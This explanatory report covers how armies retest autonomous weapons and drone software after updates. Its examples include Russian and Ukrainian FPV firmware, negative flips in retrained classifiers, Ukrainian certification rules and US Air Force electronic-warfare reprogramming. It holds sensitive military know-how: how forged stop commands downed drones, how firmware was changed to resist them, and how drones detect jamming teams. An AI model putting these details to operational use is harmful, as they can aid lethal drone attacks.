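# Retesting autonomous weapons when their software changes during a war

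## What a software update does to earlier test results

An autonomous weapon, once a person switches it on, can select and attack a target without further human action. Its software selects the target, and an army can replace software far faster than an airframe or a warhead. Armed forces test a weapon before they issue it, and the results describe the software installed during the test. An update invalidates some of those results but not others, and the old test report doesn't show which. The enemy's equipment also changes. In the war in Ukraine, both sides revise their software within weeks, so a result can go out of date before the test campaign ends.

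### Autonomous weapons and how armed forces test them

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive also defines a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only individual targets or a particular group of targets that an operator has selected, although software may do the searching, tracking and final steering. The line between the two is blurry in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can fly a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that operators still had to approve each attack. The definitions may also change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered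 an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The exact boundary matters less for testing than for law, because software that only steers a drone through its last few seconds can also go wrong after an update.

Engineers verify a weapon by checking it against its written specification. They validate it by checking whether it does what its users need in the conditions they face. A seeker can match every figure in its specification and still be useless if the enemy has changed its jammers since the specification was written. Revalidation means repeating validation after a change.

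Most testing happens during development, and engineers run it. The Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) lists the purposes of this developmental testing as measuring progress, finding problems, establishing what the system can and cannot do, and checking it against the contract. In operational testing, ordinary military users operate the weapon in realistic conditions that include a simulated enemy. Regression testing means rerunning earlier tests after a change to see whether anything that worked has stopped working. It can miss problems that the earlier tests weren't designed to find. For example, a drone can pass every test built around last spring's jammer and still be brought down by this autumn's.

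Software companies now mostly build, automatically test and release software in small, frequent changes, a practice called continuous integration and delivery. The US military wants to do the same. The Department of Defense's *Software Engineering for Continuous Delivery of Warfighting Capability* (2025) describes the main difficulty as moving from large batches delivered over long periods to small increments delivered over many short cycles. The department's testing guidebook places decision points along each cycle, where someone decides whether a release may go forward. A programme therefore has to make frequent small decisions about retesting instead of the single large one it made before.

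### What a test result depends on

Suppose testers report that a drone reached its target in 45 of 50 flights under jamming. They measured that 90% success rate with one version of the drone's software, against one version of the jammer, and in one environment, with its particular terrain, weather and other radio traffic. If any of the three changes, 90% may still be a decent guess at the new success rate, but testers have not measured it.

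The Department of Defense's definition of failure covers all of this. Its list of causes includes coding errors in the weapon's software, jamming, spoofing (feeding a receiver false signals), decoys and other enemy countermeasures, and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

Test results depend most on the version of the enemy's system when they concern interaction behaviour, meaning how a weapon responds to systems that are also responding to it. A drone under jamming hops to a new frequency, the jammer follows, and the drone hops again. The outcome depends on both systems, so testers learn little about it by studying the drone alone. Replaying a recording of the jammer doesn't help much either, because a recording does not react to the drone. Two friendly systems can also react to each other in this way. In both cases, an update to either system creates a new pair that the earlier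 tests did not cover.

### Changes to data, code and learned models

Some updates change only a table of data. The sensors and jammers on a military aircraft use a mission data file, a library of known radars and other threats that engineers store separately from the program that reads it. Suppose an enemy radar starts sending its pulses slightly faster, and analysts widen the range of pulse rates in its library entry to match. If the wider range overlaps the entry for an allied radar, the aircraft could label an ally as hostile. Every test of the program would still pass because the program hasn't changed. Because the effect of one entry depends on all the others, an edit of a few digits can change how the aircraft identifies other radars.

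Changing one function in a weapon's program code can affect others because they share memory, processor time and subroutines. Some lines also affect the weapon's behavior far more than others. Engineers describe a weapon as moving between operating states, such as searching, tracking and engaging, and editing a single line may change the condition that moves it from tracking to engaging.

Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, found that overall accuracy can hide changes in individual results after a small code change, though they tested video software, not a weapon. They showed a model 506 pairs of clips, one physically possible and one impossible, and had it pick the possible one under four settings. They then fixed the scoring program, which had been averaging blank padding into the scores. Accuracy moved only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but 11 pairs changed their result,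 and 8 of those switched between right under all four settings and wrong under all four. A second revision, which altered one option in the scoring program, raised accuracy by 2.6 points and changed 214 results, 114 for the worse and 100 for the better. The number of pairs judged correctly fell from 228 to 226, and accuracy rose only because more pairs ended in a tie, which the calculation excludes.

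Two revisions of one program are too few to show how common this is, but they show that a steady or rising average is poor evidence that the results behind it are unchanged. In both cases the testers changed their own software, while the model under test stayed the same. A weapon's score could therefore change in the same way after somebody patches the simulated jammer or the script that counts hits.

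Changes to machine-learning models are even harder to review. These models learn their behaviour from examples, and retraining adjusts a very large number of internal values together, so a reviewer has no edited line to read. *RiskBlend* (2026) defines a regression fault in such a system as a case that the old version got right and the updated version gets wrong. Image researchers call this a negative flip.

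Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, measured how often an updated image classifier gets wrong what the earlier version got right. They trained a classifier on half of the thousand categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and then trained a larger replacement on all of them. The error rate on the original categories fell from 25.6% to 22.3%, but 6.1% of the test images went from right to wrong, while about 9.4% went from wrong to right. When the replacement was no larger than the original, the error rate on those categories rose to 28.4%.

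They attribute the flips to shrinking margins. A classifier gives every category a score and picks the highest, and the margin is the lead of the correct category over the runner-up. Adding new categories among the old ones reduces these leads, so a slight shift can make a previously correct decision wrong. Ricci and colleagues devised a training method that protects the old margins, and in the first comparison it reduced the flips to 3.5%. By the same mechanism, a target recogniser that has just learned a new type of truck might fail to recognise some of the tanks it used to recognise.

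*Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) recounts an earlier finding that two models can disagree in this way even without new categories, when they differ only in their random starting values. Ordinary accuracy scores also miss a loss of robustness. In a pilot study of text classifiers, *Alteron* (2026) found that retraining sometimes raised accuracy while making the model easier to disrupt with small surface changes to the input. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how an updated model can be fooled by hostile inputs that the old one withstood. This should worry an army most, because an enemy who designs decoys and camouflage is searching for those inputs, and a regression suite of ordinary pictures will not contain them.

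A further problem is that when a machine has several learned parts, changing one can affect how well the whole machine works. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, simulated a two-armed robot that fits a peg into a hole, with a separately trained module for each phase of the job. One candidate module succeeded 88% of the time when tested alone, while none of the other candidates succeeded more than 32% of the time. Including or leaving out that module changed the success rate of the whole task by up to 52 percentage points.

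### How quickly a result expires

A simple model illustrates how quickly a test result can expire. Its rates are invented and are not estimates for any real war. Suppose each side makes changes that would alter the test result, and that these changes occur at random, independently of the other side's, at an average rate of r per week. The chance that one side makes no such change in t weeks is exp(−rt), the standard formula for random events at a steady rate. The chance that neither side makes one is the product of the two sides' chances, exp(−2rt).

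The table gives the chance that the tested pairing is still current when the test ends. The last column assumes that the testing side makes no changes during the test, so the chance reduces to exp(−rt).

| Relevant changes on each side | Two-day test | Two-week test | Two-week test, own software frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 56% | 1.8% | 14% |
| One every four weeks | 87% | 37% | 61% |
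| One every ten weeks | 94% | 67% | 82% |

Freezing one's own software is of limited help because the enemy keeps changing theirs. Shorter tests help more, but they are less precise. If a unit flies ten trials a day and sees no dangerous event in two days, those 20 trials rule out only rates above about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. Two weeks without a dangerous event, or 140 trials, lower that limit to about 2%. But if each side makes a relevant change every four weeks on average, the odds are nearly two to one that at least one side has made such a change during those two weeks.

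The model treats changes as random and independent, but an enemy alters a jammer because the last drone update worked. A successful update may therefore shorten its own useful life. The model also treats expiry as all or nothing, when a result against last month's jammer usually still carries some information about this month's. Correcting these simplifications would change the numbers but would not remove the basic difficulty.

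The bottom row of the table can also describe two armies that each change something every week, when only a tenth of those changes matter. The pace of updating is the same as in the top row, but the chance that a two-week test still applies is 67% instead of 1.8%. A great deal therefore depends on telling which changes matter. A tester who knows that one change in ten is relevant, but can't tell whether this week's is, has to either retest everything or risk relying on results that no longer apply.

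Engineers can trace which parts of an ordinary program depend on an edited line and rerun only the tests that touch those parts. Qin and colleagues point out that this analysis doesn't work for a retrained module, whose source code may not have changed. On their simulated robot, they tried substitutes that require less testing. Measuring how differently the candidate modules behaved failed to identify the module that mattered. Testing the new module alone worked better and agreed with the reference verdict on 75% of 48 updates. Rerunning the whole task also scored 75%, partly because the rule for accepting an update allowed a five-point drop and the reference verdict allowed none. A mixture of the two methods reached 81% with half the testing of a full rerun. Its verdict was still wrong for nearly one update in five, in a simulator with no opponent. When the change is on the enemy's side,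 testers have no source code to trace or module to test, only intercepted signals, captured wreckage and their own side's losses.

### The untested update and the outdated weapon

An army that installs an update without retesting it may put the same new fault into every weapon of a type on the same day. The fault might only ground the weapons, or it might lead them to attack civilians or their own side.

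An army that holds back an update until testing finishes sends its troops out with a weapon that tested well but that the enemy may already know how to beat. The Department of Defense lists spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. A weapon whose software is older than the enemy's methods of deception could strike the wrong place as well as miss its target.

US policy recognises both dangers. Directive 3000.09 calls for retesting after changes. Before senior officials approve certain autonomous weapons for use, it also requires proof that engineers can reprogram them fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Department of Defense says that minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, rather than never firing. Its testing guidebook says that the desire for speed must not come at the expense of quality and security.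 None of this guidance specifies how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other.

Commanders are likely to see problems from outdated software far more often than problems from an untested update, whatever the true size of each risk. When a weapon's software is out of date, drones miss and crews complain within days. A rare misidentification might not turn up in hundreds of flights, and when it does, the explosion may destroy the evidence of its cause.

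Whether retesting is worth the delay also depends on what the update changes. If it gives new radio channels to a drone whose pilot still chooses the target, a mistake would most likely mean a lost drone, and waiting two weeks would probably do more harm than that. If it retrains the recogniser in a weapon that selects its own targets, a mistake can kill people whom nobody meant to attack, and the experiments on retraining give good reason to expect some new mistakes even when average performance improves.

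## Drone firmware in the war in Ukraine

Most small attack drones on both sides in Ukraine run software that hobbyists wrote. Pilots of these first-person-view (FPV) drones wear goggles that show the picture from the drone's camera. An open-source program called Betaflight runs on the flight controller, the small computer that drives the motors and triggers the payload. A second program, ExpressLRS, carries commands from the pilot's hand controller to the drone. Both are firmware, meaning software stored on a device's chips, and anyone who can program is free to rewrite them. A group of Russian enthusiasts has been rewriting them since 2024. One of the group's changes led to injuries on its own side, even though new radio firmware for a piloted drone looks like a low-risk update.

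### The Russian versions

A master sergeant in the Swedish Armed Forces traced the group's work in an article for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences. The group began by collecting donations for Russian units. In 2024 it started modifying ExpressLRS, and that August it named the result TLRS, said to stand for "Totalitarian LRS", and numbered it version 5.2. The tenth version followed almost a year later. The group says it has since stopped developing TLRS, though the sergeant thinks drone units probably still share it on the messaging app Telegram. The group is still developing TBF, its version of Betaflight, and released version 7.7 on 16 December 2025. By April 2026 the developers had worked with a Russian unit called Hugin to build a configuration tool for TBF 8 and above, according to www1.ru's *Domestic software for FPV drones created by Russian military* (2026). They planned to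 release the tool publicly once they had finished TBF itself.

Smaller updates came out every month and sometimes every two weeks. The developers also knew which version still worked best in each area. The sergeant takes both facts as signs that troops were regularly sending reports to the developers. The new features look like things a crew would ask for, such as the ability to change the video channel in mid-flight or hide on-screen data that would reveal where the pilots launched from.

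If the developers had to keep track of which firmware version worked where, the newest one can't have been the best everywhere. An older version might do better on a stretch of front where the opposing Ukrainian forces had different equipment, so a test result for one sector may not hold in the next.

The sergeant counted at least 25 competing Russian builds, of which about four received regular updates during 2025, and attributes the survival of some builds over others to real-world use. That is probably part of the explanation, but crews may also choose a build because their friends use it or because its author answers messages, and neither reason is much evidence of how it performs under jamming. An abandoned build also stays on the drones that already carry it, so one force can end up flying several versions at once.

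### The disabled motor stop

On an unmodified drone, the motors can stop in two ways. The pilot can send a stop command, which pilots call disarming. The drone can also lose its radio link, which leaves the pilot with no control over the aircraft, according to the Betaflight documentation. A function called failsafe then takes over. Depending on the settings, it may cut the motors and let the drone drop, hold the throttle at a fixed value, or fly the drone home by satellite navigation.

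Ukrainian electronic warfare operators found a way to crash Russian drones by imitating the pilot's signal and sending commands to stop the motors in mid-air or turn the drone upside down. The drones could not distinguish the forged commands from real ones.

The TLRS developers responded with three changes. They claimed to have replaced the algorithm that makes the transmitter and receiver hop between channels, so that the stream of commands would be harder for an outsider to fake, though a skilled opponent may still manage it. They lengthened the time a drone flies on without a signal before failsafe cuts in. They also disabled the ability to stop the motors in flight, so the drone ignores even a perfectly forged stop command, but also the pilot's own.

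According to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences article, this meant that a legitimate operator could not turn off the motors once the drone was armed, and some injuries followed. The article doesn't give the number of injuries or their circumstances. Someone could have been hurt reaching for a drone whose propellers kept turning after it tipped over at launch, or after a soldier armed it by accident on a workbench.

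The developers changed how the firmware switches a drone from armed to stopped. They wanted to protect drones in the air, but pilots arm a drone on the ground, before take-off, and the change also applied there, where it had no benefit and did some harm. Perhaps the firmware could not reliably distinguish flying from standing still with the motors running.

The table lists four simple tests of the stop function. Its entries follow from the description of the change, not from test logs, and they assume the common setting in which failsafe cuts the motors.

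| Test | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy forges a stop command in flight | Motors stop | Motors keep running |
| Radio link drops in flight | Motors stop within seconds | Drone flies on for longer |
| Pilot sends a stop command in flight | Motors stop | Motors keep running |
| Pilot sends a stop command on the ground | Motors stop | Motors keep running |

The developers intended the changes in the first two rows, and a team that tested only against Ukrainian countermeasures would have seen two successes and missed the regression in the last row. To catch it, a tester removes the propellers, clamps the drone to a bench, arms it, sends the stop command from the paired hand controller and checks that the motors stop. This takes about a minute and needs no jammer or flight, so even a group that releases an update every two weeks could test every release.

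A failed test would not necessarily have stopped the release. Forged commands were bringing down drones, so the developers might have accepted the risk to their own crews. But they could have warned the crews first, or tried to keep the stop command working until take-off. The third row is harder to judge. The developers wanted the drone to ignore stop commands in flight, but this also takes away one of the pilot's ways to abandon an attack. A pilot who sees a civilian step out beside the target can no longer make the drone drop, and can steer it away only while the link holds.

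Forged stop commands used to bring the drone down, but the developers later found a way to use them to detect Ukrainian electronic warfare teams. TBF 7.7 reportedly warns the pilot whenever the drone receives a stop command, so a pilot who hasn't sent one knows that a capable team is nearby. Ukrainian testers who had tried their forgery on an early TLRS drone could not have learned from the result that it would later reveal their presence.

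### The Ukrainian versions

Ukraine has its own modified versions of the same two programs, MILELRS for the radio link and MILBETA for the flight controller. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen describes a January 2026 visit to a Ukrainian drone strike unit's workshop. The firmware shows pilots in real time how they are being jammed, switches channels automatically and can use several receivers at once. Schwennesen found it "remarkably resistant to Russian jamming".

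That record mainly covers one kind of attack, drowning out signals with noise. Schwennesen adds that the channel-hopping pattern is predictable enough for an enemy to forge in theory, but that the Russians are much better at broadcasting noise across a wide band than at systematic forgery. Combat has therefore shown much less about how MILELRS would cope with forged commands, and its good record would be a poor guide to its performance if the Russians learned to send them.

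It is hard to say which side's firmware is better. In March 2026 a Russian drone technician told the state news agency TASS that his side's software included protection against forged signals and that Ukraine's was weaker (*All Russian FPV drones run on domestic firmware*). Schwennesen, who openly sympathises with Ukraine, describes Ukrainian engineering as more refined. Neither offers a side-by-side trial, and each side's firmware has been used against a different opponent.

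In the workshop that Schwennesen visited, unit engineers write custom firmware and assemble and test the drones before anyone adds the explosive. In the International Defense Legion of Ukraine's *How FPV drones are prepared for combat missions*, an engineer platoon commander similarly says that the engineers test, rework and reprogram the drones they receive to suit current conditions. The software on a drone in combat may therefore not be the software its manufacturer tested. Since these workshops are the last stop before the front, they would be a good place for the bench test of the motor stop.

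### Software that steers to the target

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last part of its attack, usually by keeping a camera locked on the target. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls the current stage "task-level autonomy". This stage includes terminal guidance, automatic tracking and assisted navigation, but not fully independent weapons.

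Such software changes how jamming affects a drone. Losing the radio link may end an unmodified hobby drone's flight, but a TLRS drone keeps flying for longer. Ukraine's TFL-1 guidance system reduces the effect of jamming even more.

Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn explain in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* that a human chooses the target, and the drone can then continue by itself if the link fails. Russia has been testing something similar on the Geran-2, its long-range attack drone. *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios* (Aris, 2026) describes a "Geran Seeker" variant in which an operator locks onto a target, such as a locomotive, from about a kilometre away and the drone guides itself in.

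Once the drone loses its link to the operator, nobody can correct a mistake. Testers therefore need to know whether the drone stays on the vehicle the operator chose, and what it does if smoke hides that vehicle and another one drives past.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, gives the fullest account of how Ukrainian developers check such software. A volunteer team called Avengers, later part of the Ministry of Defence, began in 2022 by training models on footage from fixed cameras along major roads. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, their equipment stopped moving freely along most roads, and the models became much less useful. The team switched to drone footage, in which angles, resolutions and object sizes varied far more.

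Volunteers and private companies label this footage to a common standard, and the team collects it in what it calls a universal military data set. Vetted manufacturers can request the part that matches their drone's camera and usual altitude, and train their models on it inside the ministry's protected system. The team keeps a validation set, which doesn't overlap with the training data, to check the models. For a particular Russian tank, the validation set includes pictures of it in different colours, under camouflage, hidden in bushes and behind anti-drone netting.

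Keeping the training and validation pictures separate is sound practice, because a model can score well on pictures it has already seen without having learned much. If the team runs every new version on the same validation pictures, it can also count the negative flips that each update causes. But a fixed set of pictures can only contain disguises that somebody has already photographed. It also tests only recognition, and not how the drone performs when a target drives away or sets off a smoke grenade as it approaches.

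Conditions at the front also shorten the range at which these systems recognise targets. CSIS puts it at about one kilometre on average in combat and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. A manufacturer that tested only on clear days could promise twice the range that crews would get on average.

### What Ukraine requires before and after a change

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence approves new weapons through a process called codification, which ends with a NATO stock number. Under the ministry's guidance, *Codification of military equipment samples*, the manufacturer writes a test programme, runs the tests and submits a report confirming every characteristic it has declared. Officials then check the report against those claims. If the papers are complete, the whole process takes no more than 10 days, according to the ministry's *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*.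 The ministry can work this quickly because it mainly reviews evidence that manufacturers have gathered. In *Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare* (2026), it reports approving 565 Ukrainian-made drone systems since the start of the year.

The guidance also covers changes to a model already in production. A manufacturer that improves the model's performance or alters its operating conditions must carry out "type tests". The tests must be broad enough to show how the change affects performance, but the manufacturer draws up the programme that sets their scope. A military representative agrees the programme and selects the samples, a commission appointed by the manufacturer runs the tests, and the head of the company approves the report. The manufacturer can skip the tests when it corrects an error that affects neither performance nor operating conditions.

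These rules deal with design documents and production batches but don't mention software. On a plain reading, they would require type tests for a firmware release that improves resistance to jamming. A manufacturer could hardly go through the procedure every two weeks, so it would have a reason to label its updates as corrections. The rules might also have missed a fault like the disabled motor stop. If a manufacturer never declared the stop command as a characteristic of the drone, its report would not have to confirm that the command works.

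The government loosened the process on 2 March 2026. The law firm Sayenko Kharenko explains in *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* that manufacturers now approve their own technical specifications. For drones and tactical electronic warfare equipment, they also issue their own quality certificates and take full responsibility for declared performance and safety. The ministry confirms in *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification* that buying these systems requires no additional state oversight. Its announcement doesn't address updates, so it doesn't establish how much of the type-test procedure still applies when a drone's software changes.

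Holding manufacturers responsible can work if someone can trace a failure back to them. That is hard when the drone has blown up, and even harder when unit engineers have replaced its firmware since the manufacturer signed the certificate.

Brave1, the Ukrainian government's programme for new defence technology, lets developers show that their products work under jamming. According to Robotics Press' *Ukraine tests next-generation bomber drones with longer range, secure communication*, 18 teams demonstrated bomber drones in a 20-kilometre-deep electronic warfare zone in March 2026. This second-hand account describes a comparison of new models. A drone that did well there would still need another test after its next update.

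The ministry also relies on results from the front when it decides what to buy. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency welcomes a policy of spending most of the money on systems with proven combat performance (NACP, *Ministry of Defense implements new approach to UAV procurement following NAPC recommendations*). These results accumulate quickly. The Air Baby interceptor drone entered combat in February 2026 and by the end of May ranked tenth for interceptions under the Army Bonus+ scheme (LB.ua, 2026). But a ranking by product name combines results from every software version the product has carried. If an update made the Air Baby worse, its rank might not fall for weeks.

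### How often the software changes

People close to the war disagree about how fast its technology changes. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, quotes a participant who says that changes come weekly and that reviewing developments every few months isn't enough. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports a slower estimate from Maria Berlinska, who heads a Ukrainian drone project. She said at a forum in Kyiv in September 2026 that technology at the front can now change within several months.

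Firmware comes closest to the claimed weekly updates, but no single build in the record was updated that often. TLRS went from version 5.2 to version 10 in a little under a year, or about ten weeks per major version, with smaller updates every two to four weeks. TBF seems to have slowed down, since its developers were still finishing version 8 more than three months after they released 7.7, though they may have issued smaller updates in that time.

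If four Russian groups each release an update once a month, Ukrainian jamming teams face a new release about once a week. The claim of weekly updates can therefore be true of the war as a whole even if no single program updates that often. The combined rate is the relevant one for anyone testing a jammer. It matches the fastest rate in the expiry model above if every release changes the test result, which is unlikely.

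There is less evidence on learned models. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, needs about a week to collect enough recordings when a new type of drone appears, according to CSIS. Its developers then train the model on the new sound and update every station remotely. But Zvook is a sensor, and adding one distinctive sound may well be easier than teaching a drone to recognise a vehicle whose crew keeps changing its disguise. Molloy reports four to six weeks for major modifications to long-range strike drones, including changes to guidance and navigation, with smaller changes in between.

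Hardware changes more slowly than software, even when the first prototype appears quickly. A Ukrainian electronic warfare expert, Serhii Beskrestnov, first documented Russian drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable on 7 March 2024, and Molloy writes that Ukrainians replicated the idea a week later. One of the manufacturers in the study, however, had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022 and found the cable too expensive. Production of the fibre grew only in 2024 and 2025. By September 2026, about two and a half years after the Ukrainian copy, fibre-optic drones made up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, as Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%*.

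Slow changes of this kind can make more old test results obsolete than a dozen firmware updates. A jammer that worked well against radio-controlled drones has no effect on a drone controlled through a cable. Russia has made a similar change to its Geran drones, which can now navigate by comparing the ground with stored map images, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). Ukrainian tests of how well satellite jamming diverts a Geran are little help in predicting how it will affect a drone that no longer depends on satellites.

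### What combat reveals and what it misses

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, told Breaking Defense (2025) that Ukrainians are more open to trying things than cautious Western bureaucracies. Combat has an advantage as a test because no test range can fully reproduce a real enemy who reacts and uses current equipment. Officials also treat combat as the standard of proof. Rozouvan's *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* quotes Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's chief of electronic and cyber warfare, as saying in July 2026 that software for coordinating drone swarms exists but "is not combat proven yet". By that standard, though, someone has to use the software in combat before it has passed the test.

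Crews notice quickly when drones stop reaching their targets, but they often can't tell why. Schwennesen writes that Russian jammers mainly try to blind the pilot by filling the video with static. The screen can also turn to static when the drone flies behind a hill or has a software fault, and crews rarely get the drone back to examine it. Because jamming is so common in this war, they are likely to blame it.

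A small fault can easily go unnoticed among these losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 in every 100 drones fail to reach their targets, and that a bad update raises this to 33. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst would need about 3,800 flights with each version. A unit that flies 20 drones a day would need more than a year to make that many flights. Ukraine as a whole used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, by Molloy's figures, so it would need little more than a day. But analysts can compare the versions only if units record which one each drone was running and how each flight ended. Even then, differences between sectors would complicate the comparison.

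The best-known figure for autonomous guidance is an average across many drones and units, so it can't show whether last month's firmware release was better than the one before it. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, although the midpoints of the two ranges give a fivefold one. Ukrainian forces, it adds, expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not at an exact point. An improvement this large is probably real even if the figures are rough.

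Crews are also more likely to report faults that occur near them. The disabled motor stop was discovered because it hurt people standing next to the drone. If a terminal guidance update made drones slightly more likely to switch to the wrong vehicle after losing their link, the crew would not see the mistake because their screen would already be blank. Both armies use reconnaissance drones to check the results of strikes, and these can show some of what happened, but when nobody is watching, the mistake goes unrecorded. The footage that developers use for training has a similar gap because heavy jamming destroys many of the pictures that drones send back.

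Some lost drones turn up far from the battlefield. Aris writes that Estonia pressed Ukraine to tighten its controls after drones strayed into Baltic airspace. Horowitz and colleagues mention an explosion in a Romanian port after electronic warfare pushed a Ukrainian sea drone off course. People notice an explosion in a port in a country at peace, but a drone that flies on without its pilot and comes down in a village near the front may look like one more attack among many, and the developers who lengthened its flight time may never hear about it.

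## Electronic warfare reprogramming in the US Air Force

Drone developers in Russia and Ukraine worked out how to update their software during the war. The US Air Force has spent decades organising similar updates for the radar warning receivers and jammers on its aircraft. When an enemy radar starts sending a new signal, engineers rewrite the data these devices use, test the result in a laboratory and send it to squadrons around the world. Written rules cover the deadlines, the tests and who decides whether to load the new data. Since 2023 the unit responsible has been trying to finish the process within three hours.

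### The mission data file

A radar warning receiver alerts a pilot when a radar is tracking the aircraft and, if it can, identifies the type of radar. It measures the incoming pulses, including their frequency, length and repetition rate, and looks for a match in its mission data file. Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023), in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study for the Air Force, compare this matching to a memory game. Operators originally searched tables by hand. A modern receiver may record hundreds of parameters, and the file can also contain a prepared response to each threat.

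The idea of updating the data separately from the program dates from the mid-1960s. Engineers then had to burn program code into memory chips, so changing a data file was much quicker. It is still much quicker today, since a routine change to the program can take up to two years to reach the aircraft.

The separation also limits what an update can do, because a file can describe only the kinds of signals and responses that its designers provided for. New data can still change an aircraft's behaviour considerably, and Vedula and colleagues write that engineers must fully validate a file before operational aircraft use it. The separation between data and program is also imperfect in practice. Programmers told the RAND team that when a program change would take too long, they sometimes put a workaround in the data file to make the system behave as needed. A later program update can conflict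 with the workaround, and engineers may then have to test the two together again.

### From a new signal to a loaded file

The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2026) describes a procedure with four stages: detecting a change, working out its effect, reprogramming, and delivering the result. The manual dates from 2021, and one fighter wing supplemented it in March 2026.

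Analysts compare intercepted signals with the records and flag any that have changed. Aircrews can also start the process by reporting that their equipment did not work as expected. Intelligence specialists then judge whether the new signal is a real capability of the enemy system, but the reprogramming centre starts work without waiting for their answer.

Engineers next use analysis and laboratory tests to determine how the current equipment handles the signal. They may decide to do nothing, advise different tactics, rewrite the data or the program, or change the hardware. They also send the affected units an interim recommendation, so a crew may receive new tactics before new data. Flying around a radar requires no software release or retest, although it may make the mission harder.

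If the engineers rewrite the data, they draw on databases that describe US military, foreign military and commercial transmitters as well as enemy radars, because a receiver has to tell all of these apart. The manual requires a laboratory test of the new file but accepts any of three methods: feeding signals into the real equipment (hardware-in-the-loop testing), running a computer simulation, or carrying out a "critical analysis". Only hardware-in-the-loop testing can reveal a fault in how the actual receiver handles the file. A flight test follows only "if required".

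Engineers also check that the file works with the ground equipment that maintenance crews use to load and verify it. In an emergency, they send out new mission data before doing this compatibility check, but they always do the check for a change to the program.

The centre distributes the file over a classified network, with a message explaining what will happen if a unit does or doesn't load the change. Higher command then authorises loading, normally without ordering it, and a commander decides which software the aircraft will carry. The unit reports any problems within three working days of finishing. The message covers both the danger of a new fault and the danger of outdated data, and US guidance on autonomous weapons doesn't resolve how to weigh one against the other.

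### How long the cycle takes

The manual sets three priority levels. During combat, a centre works around the clock on an emergency change and aims to release it within 24 hours of confirming that aircraft need it. The goal for an urgent change is 72 hours. Routine changes wait for a scheduled update, and squadrons load them when their training and maintenance schedules allow. The 51st Fighter Wing, at Osan Air Base in South Korea, gives itself 120 days to load a routine change on every affected aircraft.

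Vedula and colleagues asked people who did the work how long each step took in 2021. The table gives their estimates for mission data, except for two short steps and the testing.

| Step | Best case | Usual case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse the signal | Up to an hour | 1 to 4 days | 3 months |
| Study the radar or jammer that sent it | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
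| Write the mission data | Within a week | 6 months | Never, for lack of intelligence |
| Load the aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or not at all |

These experts said that even an emergency update for one known threat took weeks or months. That doesn't necessarily contradict the manual's 24 hours, which run from when someone confirms the need for a change to when the centre releases the file. They exclude the time spent collecting intelligence beforehand and loading the file onto aircraft afterwards.

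Testing and certifying mission data takes hours, while the intelligence work takes days at best and usually months. Skipping tests would therefore have saved very little time for most of the history of this practice, and it becomes tempting only when everything else is fast. The RAND team adds that automating a single step would mostly lengthen the queue at the next one, because people and laboratory computers are scarce at every step.

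### The three-hour goal

The Air Force brought much of this work together in June 2021 by creating the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, based mainly at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Its commander at the time, Colonel Joshua Koslov, said in AFA's *A Fireside Chat with Col. Joshua Koslov, 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing Commander* (2023) that the wing reprogrammed more than 70 systems. Each system had its own programme office and requirements, so the wing found it almost impossible to move data between aircraft types.

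Koslov explained the need for speed with an imagined first night of a war over Taiwan. Four F-35s lead a strike with the best data available, an enemy radar switches to a mode nobody has seen before, and one F-35 goes down. Armed forces keep such modes secret in peacetime so that the enemy can't prepare for them. The wing would have to turn the signal that led to the pilot's death into new data for every aircraft that has to fly the same route.

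Crews at a recent Red Flag, the Air Force's large combat exercise, had similarly suffered simulated losses because the threats they met did not match their data. A check of the aircraft showed that the files had loaded correctly. The wing's engineers then practised rewriting the data quickly enough for the next sortie. Koslov's host, the retired general Bruce Wright, recalled that an Eglin team had inspected jamming pods in Qatar in December 1990 and found that the pods would not have worked in the opening days of the Gulf War.

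In autumn 2023, Koslov told reporters that the wing updated F-15s and B-52s every quarter and that this wasn't good enough. He called a three-hour turnaround the wing's "moonshot", according to Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven*. He later attributed the three-hour figure to an Air Force instruction and the needs of joint commanders, although the reprogramming manual sets a goal of 24 hours.

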